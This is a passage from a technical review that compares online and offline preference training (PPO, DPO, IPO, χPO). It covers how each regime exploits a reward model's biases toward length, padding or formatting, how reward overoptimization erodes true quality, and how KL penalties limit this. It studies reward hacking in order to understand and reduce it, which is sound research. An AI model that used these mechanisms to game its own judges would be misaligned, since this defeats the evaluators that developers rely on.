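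In the same experiments, the judge's instructions strongly affected the length of online DPO's answers. Under the normal prompt, which asked PaLM 2-L to favour helpful answers, they averaged about 120 tokens on the helpfulness task. Asking it to favour "helpful and short" answers reduced the average to about 90, and asking for "helpful and very short" answers reduced it to about 40. Human ratings fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, though even the shortest answers rated slightly above the starting policy's 3.19. Some of the added length was therefore useful and should not count as judge bias.

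DPO also responds to changes in the judge. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) shows sample answers from Gemma2 and Llama3 before and after DPO. Training on labels from an ordinary reward model increased the answers' length, bold type and number of paragraphs. With labels from a debiased version, the number of paragraphs rose only from five to six for Gemma2 and did not change for Llama3. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the effect is.

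*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) compared an offline variant of DPO with PPO and GRPO for reducing social bias, such as stereotypes about race or gender. GRPO reduced it most. However, the offline policy learned from favourable and unfavourable answers prepared in advance, while PPO and GRPO optimized the scores of a separate reward model. The results therefore don't show whether the difference came from sampling new responses or from using a different source of feedback. They also measure how well training removes an unwanted feature, whereas a biased judge causes training to add one.

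### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The main alternative explanations recur across these experiments, and each calls for a different control.

| What differed besides the regime | Where it occurred | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Guo and colleagues; Reddy and colleagues | Use one frozen judge for every run |
| Whether a fitted reward model came between labels and policy | Hahm and colleagues; Singhal and colleagues | Have the same reward model label the offline pairs |
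| The training algorithm | Every comparison of PPO with DPO | Use the same loss and optimizer |
| The learning rate and batch size | Hahm and colleagues | Use the same settings for every run |
| The strength of the drift penalty | Zhang and colleagues; Hahm and colleagues | Use the same β and compare at equal KL divergence |
| The reference policy | Iterative against one-shot DPO in Zhang and colleagues | Test resets separately |
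| Room for the feature to increase | The keyword in Hahm and colleagues; length on Stack in Singhal and colleagues | Compare policies before they reach a limit |

DPO can run both online and offline, so a clean experiment could use it throughout. Lanchantin and colleagues already varied how often DPO refreshes the model that writes the responses, which makes it possible to change the regime while keeping the loss the same. The judge could be a reward model with a planted bonus of known size. Four runs would then separate the changes that happened together in Zhang and colleagues' iterative training:

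| Who writes the responses | Reference policy stays fixed | Reference policy resets each round |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Ordinary offline DPO | Shows the effect of resets alone |
| Current policy | Shows the effect of fresh responses alone | Iterative DPO |

Each run would use the same prompts in the same order, with the same number of labels and updates. A fifth run could take all the pairs from the run with fresh responses and a fixed reference policy, shuffle them, and train a new copy of the starting policy on them. If this copy became equally biased, the content of the pairs would explain the bias, and it would not matter that the policy in the earlier run had produced them during its own training.

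All five runs would also need a control in which the judge gives no bonus. Testing both a rare feature and a common one would show whether the online advantage depends on the starting rate, as the results for bold type and lists suggest. Repeating each run several times would show how much the bias rate varies by chance.

The most informative result would be a plot of bias rate against KL divergence throughout training for the two runs with a fixed reference policy. If the curves coincide, fresh responses do not make the policy more biased at a given distance from the start, though they may make it drift faster. If the curve for fresh responses is higher, online sampling moves the policy further towards the judge's bias for the same KL divergence.

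## Which regime loses more true quality as it drifts from its starting point?

A bias rate does not measure how much true quality each regime gains or loses. That requires a second evaluator, and people are too expensive to rate every checkpoint of every run, so most researchers use a larger model's ratings as the measure of true quality. Their results mostly favour online training, except when the online judge approximates the larger model poorly.

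### A gold judge and its imitators

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality and called them the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized the score of a small model, called the proxy reward, and tracked the gold reward along the way.

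They optimized the proxy reward with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. The picked responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones, with a KL divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is about 5.9 for $n$ = 1,000 and 10 for $n$ = 60,000. Under both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. PPO followed the curve that Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to offline training. For best-of-n, with $d$ again as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the starting policy was

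$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

This curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times that at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000. Under both methods, larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so quality declined later. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

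PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or decline. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across different algorithms. A policy can drift far without affecting either reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

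### The same loss online and offline

Tang and colleagues adapted this design to compare the two regimes. They trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on existing comparisons and used it to relabel the same pairs. They then used the relabelled pairs to train both the offline policies and the proxy preference model that judged the online policies. The proxy and the policies each had 770 million parameters. Both regimes used the IPO loss, so differences between PPO and DPO do not affect the comparison.

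The experiment covered four datasets: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on answers. The gold model measured quality by comparing each checkpoint's responses to 2,048 training prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was a policy trained online against the gold model.

Both regimes overoptimized on all four datasets, with win rates that rose and then fell as the policy drifted. At equal KL divergence, online policies generally won more often. Their peak win rate was higher on every dataset, by a larger margin on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. Offline training peaked lower even though it had more chances to do well. The researchers pooled its results over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, but used one setting for all the online runs. That setting came partly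 from earlier tuning on summarization.

The warning about KL divergence applies less strongly here because both regimes used the same loss. Even so, a lower offline win rate at equal KL divergence could mean that more of the offline drift had no effect on quality, not that offline training exploited errors more. The difference in peak height is the stronger result because it does not depend on how one measures drift.

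### Why did fresh responses help?

One possible explanation is that an online policy sees a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new offline policy on them. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting policy and every update are the same. When they shuffled the pairs, the offline policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses can be slightly out of date. On Chatbot Arena, however, the shuffled pairs brought the offline policy close to the online result.

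Full shuffling gives an early policy many responses that only a later policy would normally write. The same mismatch may explain why better responses did not help offline training. The researchers generated new pairs with the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting policy, even though the labels were better than the proxy's. Pairing responses from the starting policy with responses from the online policy at step 800 worked about as well as the original data, but pairing step-800 responses with the final policy's did not. Offline training seems to need at least one response in each pair to resemble what the starting policy would write.

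Poor recognition of good answers does not explain why the offline policies did worse. The online policies ordered slightly fewer than half of the original pairs correctly, far fewer than the offline policies did, but still wrote better responses. Among offline checkpoints, higher accuracy did not go with a higher win rate. These results concern only the policy's accuracy, and the proxy's accuracy may still matter a great deal.

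The contrastive loss explains at most part of the difference. When the researchers replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the probability of the winning response, online training kept its advantage on two of three datasets. On Chatbot Arena the regimes were about equal, with offline training slightly ahead at high KL divergence. Under this loss, the shuffled online pairs gave nearly the same results as the online run, so the order of the data matters less for some losses than others.

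The online advantage shrank only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and offline training on the shuffled online pairs shrank much more. The experiments used older T5 models, so the size of the advantage may differ for current models.

### What a gold judge hides

The gold model both labelled the pairs and scored the policies. If its scores favoured long answers for no good reason, the evaluation would count longer answers as an improvement. The experiment by Tang and colleagues therefore tests how much damage the proxy's fitting errors do, but not what happens when the labelling judge is biased. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their own setup, which also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

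Tang and colleagues encountered one judge bias. Their preference model read two responses in order and tended to favour one position, even though its training had randomized the order. They found that online training easily exploited the remaining bias. They removed it by having the model judge every pair in both orders, so the published curves compare the regimes after this correction. A developer who missed the bias could have got a worse online result from the same data.

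### When the online judge is a poor copy

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, separated the effect of fresh responses from the effect of a fitted reward model. Their gold judge, the 340-billion-parameter reward model Nemotron-4-340B-RM, labelled the starting policy's responses to 120,000 prompts. They trained one online policy against the gold judge and another against a reward model fitted to the labelled pairs. The main loss converts the judge's scores for four responses into probabilities and trains the policy's implicit rewards to give the same probabilities.

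The table shows how often each policy beat its starting point on new prompts, according to the gold judge. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Llama 3 policy | Offline, gold labels | Online, gold judge | Online, fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 70.2% | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| 70 billion parameters | 77.1% | 85.7% | 52.9% |

Online training beat offline training by more than eight percentage points at both sizes when it used the gold judge throughout. When it used a fitted reward model instead, it did worse than offline training by 13 and 24 points. Access to the judge's exact scores does not explain this gap. The offline loss in the table received those scores and the fitted reward model did not, but ordinary offline DPO, which learned only from which response won, still reached 70.5% and 81.7%.

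During the online runs with the fitted model, the reward it assigned kept rising while the gold reward fell. The figures in the table come from the checkpoints that did best on a validation set scored by the gold judge, so a developer without access to that judge could have stopped later and ended up with a worse policy.

These results conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, whose online policies also relied on a fitted judge but outperformed the offline ones. The studies differ in models, prompts and losses, and Sun and colleagues did not try to find the best way to train a reward model. They always paired the highest-scoring response with a random one, which may have taught the fitted model little about how to rank good answers of similar quality. Whatever the cause, fresh responses improve quality only if the judge can still rank them correctly.

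The gold judge both trained and evaluated the policy, so the eight-point advantage can also be read as showing that online training is better at raising that judge's score. If the score partly rewarded padding, online training would probably have gained more from padding too.

### PPO against DPO on other evaluations

Studies that compare complete training recipes are less controlled, but they evaluate policies with something other than the training judge. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO and with DPO on human preferences about dialogue, then had GPT-4 compare the answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

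The difference was much larger on a safety task, where the starting policy had been trained on text unlike the preference data. PPO raised the share of safe responses from 41.6% to 99.5%, while DPO raised it only to 55.4%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on safe responses from the preference dataset, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label raised this to 95.8%, but made responses less helpful. Much of DPO's weakness on this task therefore came from a mismatch between the policy and the preference data, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' results.

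On programming problems, test cases replaced the learned judge, so exploiting a reward model's errors cannot explain the results. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a policy with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2% before preference training and 22.4% after PPO. After offline DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, whose labels were almost perfect, the policy solved none and often wrote meaningless code.

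PPO needed careful tuning to get its results. The starting policy solved 38.6% of the easy problems from APPS, another programming benchmark. PPO with a small batch and ordinary settings reduced this to 18.0%, but PPO with normalized advantages, a larger batch and a slowly updated reference policy raised it to 44.4%. Poorly configured online training can lose much of a policy's quality even when its judge makes almost no mistakes.

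The difference between DPO and PPO was small in a broader comparison. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on five preference datasets. Within each dataset, DPO learned from the same pairs as PPO's reward model. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks in six categories. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but was 2.5 points behind on truthfulness.

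An average can hide large losses of particular abilities. After training on Nectar, a dataset of comparisons labelled by a language model, DPO's coding score fell from 45.1 to 39.0, while PPO's was 45.6. Truthfulness rose from 56.6 to 68.1 with DPO and to 60.1 with PPO. Which regime preserved more quality on this dataset therefore depends on how much one values coding relative to truthfulness.

The results for instruction following bear more directly on judge bias. PPO's average lead in this category was only 0.1 points, but it led by 3.4 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the better answer. Ivison and colleagues also found that longer PPO training kept improving AlpacaEval results while scores fell on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, and on GSM8k, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. These scores are consistent with a policy that increasingly exploits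 preferences shared by its reward model and the evaluating model, but also with one that becomes better at conversation and worse at calculation.

A better reward model improved PPO only slightly. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 sampling, from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, largely because of better performance on math.

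### Coverage and the ease of judging

When both regimes start from the same labelled pairs, it is not obvious why either should do better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two regimes have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact solution. Fresh responses add no information about human preferences, because their labels come from a model fitted to the original ones. The shuffling experiment supports the idea that information is not the main issue, since the shuffled pairs contained all the data the online policy had learned from.

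Song and colleagues explain the gap by the coverage condition on which DPO's guarantee depends. Suppose both regimes learn a reward whose average squared error is ε on the reference policy's responses. The amount by which either falls short of the best achievable objective is then at most proportional to

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here $C$ is the coverage factor, which limits how much more probable training can make any response. An error on a rare response matters little until the policy produces that response often. Because $C$ must cover every policy for DPO but only nearby policies for online training, the online guarantee is never worse and can be much better. The theorem assumes the labellers' preferences are correct, so it too does not account for bias in the labels.

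Results from HyPO, a version of offline DPO that also penalizes drift on fresh responses, support part of this explanation. When Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary DPO, its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 8.10 to 7.75. With HyPO, the score was 8.09. On summarization, however, HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results. Controlling drift therefore recovered some of the lost quality, but it doesn't explain all of PPO's advantage.

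Swamy and colleagues propose that judging an answer is easier than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the preference pairs, and online training searches only among policies that do well under such a rule. Offline training has to learn the more complicated behaviour directly from the same pairs.

They tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using DPO and the same settings for every run. In the runs they call online, the policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, and a reward model fitted to the original pairs selected the best and the worst. These policies beat the offline ones, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of this training also further improved a finished offline DPO policy without any new human labels. By stricter definitions, this is one round of iterative DPO, because the responses came from the policy as it stood before the round. The result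 is therefore stronger evidence for using a reward model on the policy's own responses than for generating new responses at every step.

Several further tests fit the proposal. Labelling responses to almost three times as many prompts barely raised the win rate, so the benefit did not come from the amount of data. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than policies used as classifiers, although both started from the same model and data. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as equally large ones, which suggests that judging summaries is comparatively simple.

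The same argument is a reason to expect more bias online. A preference for long answers or bullet points is simpler than a preference for accuracy, so a model that learns simple rules easily may learn such preferences especially well. Singhal and colleagues' finding that their reward models followed length more closely than the labels did is consistent with this. The explanation is still a conjecture, because Swamy and colleagues measured how well the reward models ranked summaries, not which features they relied on.

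### How a better policy can also be more biased

Online training can produce both better quality and a higher bias rate because it turns more of its drift into changes that the judge rewards. In a simplified example, suppose responses vary in content, padding and an incidental feature such as word order. Under the starting policy, each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and training shifts only the averages. The KL divergence is then half the sum of the squared shifts.

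The judge's score is content plus half of padding. True quality is content minus half the square of the padding shift, so the harm grows faster than the padding does. An online policy that follows the judge exactly shifts content twice as much as padding. Assume that an offline policy learns the same ratio but also shifts the incidental feature 1.5 times as much as content, because its loss does not constrain that shift.

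| Policy | KL divergence | Content | Padding | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Offline | 8 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Online | 32 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Offline | 32 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

At a KL divergence of 8, the online policy's responses are both better and more padded than the offline policy's. At 32 they are still more padded but now worse, because the online policy has moved further past the point where padding outweighs better content. Zhang and colleagues' format experiment resembles the upper half of the table, since their online policies used more bold type than the offline policy and also won more comparisons. An evaluator biased toward padding would miss the decline at 32.

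The comparison in this example also depends on the stopping point. Both policies reach the same best quality of 2.0 with the same amount of padding, the online one at a KL divergence of 10 and the offline one at 28. If a developer stopped both at the same score from the judge, they would be equally padded and equally good. Wasted offline drift therefore can't by itself explain the higher online peaks that Tang and colleagues observed. The unconstrained changes could also make responses worse, as they did when DPO began to write meaningless code, or offline training could learn a worse balance between content and padding from the same labels.

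## How far do the KL penalty and DPO's β limit bias exploitation?

Under ideal conditions, online reinforcement learning and DPO reach the same policy when they use the same β, and that policy shows how much bias the β allows. In practice, the two penalties act on different responses, so the same β can constrain the DPO policy much less than the online one.

### How much bias the optimum allows

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. To see why, solve that formula for the reward and substitute the result into the penalized objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective then equals

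$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

Now suppose the judge adds a bonus $b$ to every response with some feature, and responses with and without the feature are equally good. The total probability of the responses with the feature gains a factor of $\exp(b/\beta)$, and the total for the others does not. Everything else cancels in the ratio, which gives the formula used earlier for bold type. With $p_0$ as the feature's share under the reference policy and $p$ as its share under the optimal one, it reads

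$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{b/\beta}$$

A starting rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of $e^5$, or 148, and the bias rate reaches 94%. With the same bonus and β = 0.5, they grow by a factor of 2.7, and the rate reaches 23%. The table also includes a feature that starts out extremely rare and a real improvement that deserves the full point the judge gives it.

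| β | 0.5-point bonus, feature starts at 10% | 0.5-point bonus, feature starts at one in a million | Real 1-point improvement, starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.015% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.0012% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.0003% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.0002% | 23% |

Raising β suppresses both the bias and the improvement, because β divides the judge's whole score, the parts due to quality and to bias alike.

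The penalty is also weak against features that are already common. Moving a feature from 10% to 94% of responses adds only about 2 to the KL divergence, and using it in every response adds 2.3. At β = 0.1, the penalty for using it in every response subtracts 0.23 points of reward, while the judge's bonus adds 0.45 points on average. A KL divergence of 50 is ordinary for DPO on summaries and is large enough to include many such biases. If a feature starts in one in a million responses, using it in every response would add 13.8 to the KL divergence and subtract 1.4 points, far more than the bonus adds. The penalty therefore protects best against strange, rare flaws and least against padding, lists and agreement with the user.

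### The same β on different responses

In online training, the KL penalty applies to every response the policy writes. Suppose the policy produces a certain response in 10% of its attempts, and the reference policy would produce it once in a million. The log ratio is 11.5, so at β = 0.1 the response loses 1.15 points of reward each time. DPO applies no such penalty to a response that appears in no labelled pair.

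Nguyen and colleagues make the difference precise by expanding the loss around the start of training. Let $\rho$ be the log ratio of the winner minus that of the loser. For DPO, the expansion is

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

The middle term pulls the policy towards the labels, and the squared term acts as the penalty. When both responses come from the current policy, as in online DPO, the squared term pushes the policy in the same direction, on average, as a true KL penalty, so β does limit bias exploitation.

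If the responses come from the reference policy instead, the match holds only near the start. Nguyen and colleagues split the squared term's effect into two parts. One pulls the listed responses back towards their original probabilities. The other pushes winners and losers down together, and this push gets stronger as the policy drifts.

An example with four possible responses and a known reward illustrates this. At high β, the squared term and the KL divergence push the policy in nearly the same direction. As β falls, the two directions quickly separate and can even become opposite, so the offline penalty weakens in the runs where the policy has the most freedom to drift.

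### Labels that never disagree

DPO's β also cannot stop the optimal policy from ruling out a response that loses every recorded comparison. The Bradley–Terry model can give a response a 100% chance of winning only if its reward lead is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimal policy then gives the loser a probability of zero at any positive β. A response can win every recorded comparison even when the true preference is less one-sided. If people prefer it 80% of the time, three independent labels all favour it in 51% of cases. A single label, which is all most datasets have per pair, always makes the preference look certain.

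β still affects how fast a policy moves. For the winner's implicit reward to lead by one point, the log ratios must differ by 10 at β = 0.1 but only by 2 at β = 0.5. A run that stops after a fixed number of steps therefore drifts less at high β, as in the 2024 summarization experiments with seven values of β. But β does not set a finite margin at which training would stop by itself.

How much this matters for a judge's bias depends on how many pairs differ in the feature. With a bonus of 0.5, responses with the feature win 62% of otherwise equal pairs. In a large dataset they also lose often, so a policy that learns one general preference for the feature learns a finite one. If only three pairs differ in the feature, there is a 24% chance that the responses with it win all three, and then nothing in the data limits the preference. A policy that memorizes individual pairs can increase their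 margins indefinitely, however many pairs differ in the feature.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that an explicit reward model offers some protection because, in practice, it underfits such labels. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty in the next stage can still counterbalance them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument that removing the reward model removes a source of regularization. But a finite score can still be far too high. At β = 0.1, a mistaken lead of three points multiplies the odds of the wrongly favored response by about ten trillion.

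Their remedy is IPO, which maximizes the probability of winning, a number between 0 and 1, in place of a reward without limits. The loss for a pair becomes

$$\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The target margin is finite, 5 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.5.

For the 0.5-point bonus, the feature raises a response's chance of winning by 12 percentage points. With β = 0.1, IPO's optimum multiplies the odds by $e^{1.2}$, or 3.4, so the bias rate rises from 10% to 27% instead of 94%. Much of this improvement comes from a change of scale, since for small reward differences IPO at a given β behaves like reward-based training at about four times that β. IPO also compresses large differences more than small ones. A four-point gap in quality counts eight times as much as the bonus under reward-based training, but only about four times as much under IPO. A weak bias therefore has more influence under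 IPO relative to a decisive difference in quality.

IPO does not close the gap between listed and unlisted responses either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its loss has a single minimum when the data cover every response the reference policy can generate. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), however, real datasets almost never supply enough constraints to guarantee a single minimum, so the KL term can fail again.

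### What the coefficient did in PPO

Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient in PPO while holding the policy and the reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger coefficient made the gold reward, their measure of true quality, level off at a smaller KL divergence. At the same KL divergence, runs with different coefficients had the same gold reward, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early.

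At the same KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones, but no measurable gain in gold reward. The extra score was therefore error in the proxy, which suggests that the penalty made the policy exploit the judge more for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues did not count particular features, so this is evidence about exploitation in general, not the rate of any one bias. They also warn that the result may be sensitive to other settings. PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

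The finding fits the formula for the optimum. A lower β moves the policy further in the direction set by the judge's scores, and changing β does not correct that direction. A penalty has one practical advantage over early stopping, since the developer need not recognize when to stop. But choosing a good β requires the same knowledge of true quality as choosing a good checkpoint.

### Reweighting the pairs

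The importance-sampling method of Nguyen and colleagues tries to give offline training the online penalty without new samples. The weight on each pair's loss is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the reference policy can generate everything the trained policy can, the weighted average equals the average online DPO would compute from fresh pairs, and the squared term again matches the KL penalty. In an ablation on summaries, capping the weight at about 2.7 gave the highest win rate.

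At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO declined, as did DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning loss, but the weighted policy stopped drifting at a KL divergence of about 30. At β = 0.1, the weighted policy drifted further than the other methods and won more comparisons, so the weighting does more than strengthen the penalty. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the weighted policy's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's answers.

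The weighted loss corrects the penalty but not the judge's bias, because it imitates online DPO, whose optimum contains the full factor of $\exp(b/\beta)$. It also imitates part of the feedback loop. Suppose a feature's share has grown from 10% to 50% and the probability ratios depend only on that feature. Responses with the feature are now five times as probable, and those without it 0.56 times as probable, so a pair that differs in the feature has a weight of 2.8. Fresh sampling would increase the number of such pairs by the same factor. However, the weights cannot add judgments of responses that the dataset lacks, so the loss does not reflect a bias that first appears in longer or stranger answers than the dataset contains.

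### A penalty that grows faster

Another approach replaces the penalty itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence charges too little for large changes in probability. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the KL-penalized optimum can make a response up to roughly $\exp(R/\beta)$ times as probable as before. They add the χ² divergence,

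$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

which lowers the limit to roughly $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the DPO loss, the change amounts to replacing the logarithm of each probability ratio $z$ with $z + \log z$. Their method, χPO, also clips extreme margins.

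The reason for choosing χ² is that it tracks how far a reward model's accuracy carries over from one policy to another. If the model's average squared error is ε² on the reference policy's responses, its average error on another policy's responses is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{(1 + D_{\chi^2})\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Penalizing $D_{\chi^2}$ therefore limits the room for error directly.

One of their constructions shows how much χPO can limit the damage from a wrong guess. A prompt has four possible responses. A safe one has a reference probability of 50% and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare ones have a probability of 0.5% each; one is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless. The fourth, also worthless, has the remaining 49%. The learner knows only that one of the rare responses is excellent, not which one. With 100 labelled pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response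 appears, and then the learner may guess wrong. With β = 0.1, a DPO policy that guesses wrong produces the worthless rare response 60% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.20, down from about 0.26 for the reference policy. With the same wrong guess, χPO produces that response 3% of the time and reaches 0.47.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

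| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO performed about equally at an ordinary setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. χPO's advantage came at settings where DPO did very badly, although χPO also declined after four passes at β = 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues also found that χPO resisted decline at β = 0.01, but in their dialogue test GPT-4 preferred its answers 67.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's.

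The faster-growing χ² penalty is less useful against a common bias than these results suggest. With β = 0.1, its optimal policy raises the frequency of the feature with a 0.5-point bonus from 10% to 39%, and that of the real one-point improvement from 10% to 72%. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.32 also raises the improvement to 72%, but raises the biased feature slightly less, to 35%. The χ² penalty mainly helps with rare, overrated responses. If the reward is two points too high for a response that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts, the optimal policy under the KL penalty at β = 0.1 produces it almost every time, while the optimal policy under the χ² penalty produces it about once in 55,000 attempts.

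Huang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that labellers prefer better responses, so it covers gaps in the data but not systematic bias in the verdicts. Methods that follow the labels more closely can make such a bias worse. Yang and colleagues warn of this for their own variant of DPO, which holds the policy more strictly to the recorded preferences, and suggest relaxing that constraint when the data are unreliable.

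### When a few responses get enormous scores

A KL penalty can fail completely if the judge occasionally gives a response an enormous, undeserved score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the judge's score as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, without any gain in quality.

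Suppose scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail, with the chance of a response scoring above $t$ equal to $1/t^3$. A policy that raises the share of responses above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average score by at least about 10 points, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the share above 100,000 to one in 10,000 gives the same gain at a KL divergence of 0.0024. With light tails, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, a 10-point gain by this method requires a KL divergence of about 10, whatever the score threshold. Heavy tails make $Z(x)$ infinite in the formula for the optimal policy, so no optimum exists at any β.

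Existing reward models do not seem to behave this way. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open models gave to random token sequences, and one model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case among the random sequences. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by about 0.02. The search could not cover every possible text. A judge whose scores have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, cannot have this problem.

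The theorem therefore has little to do with length or formatting. A bonus of half a point does not create a heavy tail, and a policy that exploits such a bonus will do so in a large share of its answers, whereas the policies in the proof misbehave once in thousands of attempts. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues instead observed that true quality declined. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in practice depend on quality, as they would if padding raised the judge's score and made the answer worse.

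### Can a stricter offline β backfire online?

Many developers run offline training first and online training afterwards. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious offline stage is an unsafe foundation for the online stage. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then trained each policy online on GSM8K mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward. They used accuracy on the problems as a stand-in for true quality. Their gap is the proxy reward divided by its starting value, minus accuracy divided by its starting value. The cumulative gap is the sum of this difference over the run, counting only the periods when it is positive.

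| Offline β | Cumulative gap | Average disagreement among the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that strict DPO makes a policy's answers less varied, and that online training then exploits the reward models' disagreements faster. The evidence is weak. Three values would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, so their report of statistical significance cannot be right. The online penalty was also proportional to the offline β, up to a rescaling at each step. The strictest policy therefore differed from the loosest in both stages, so the experiment cannot show that offline training caused the result.

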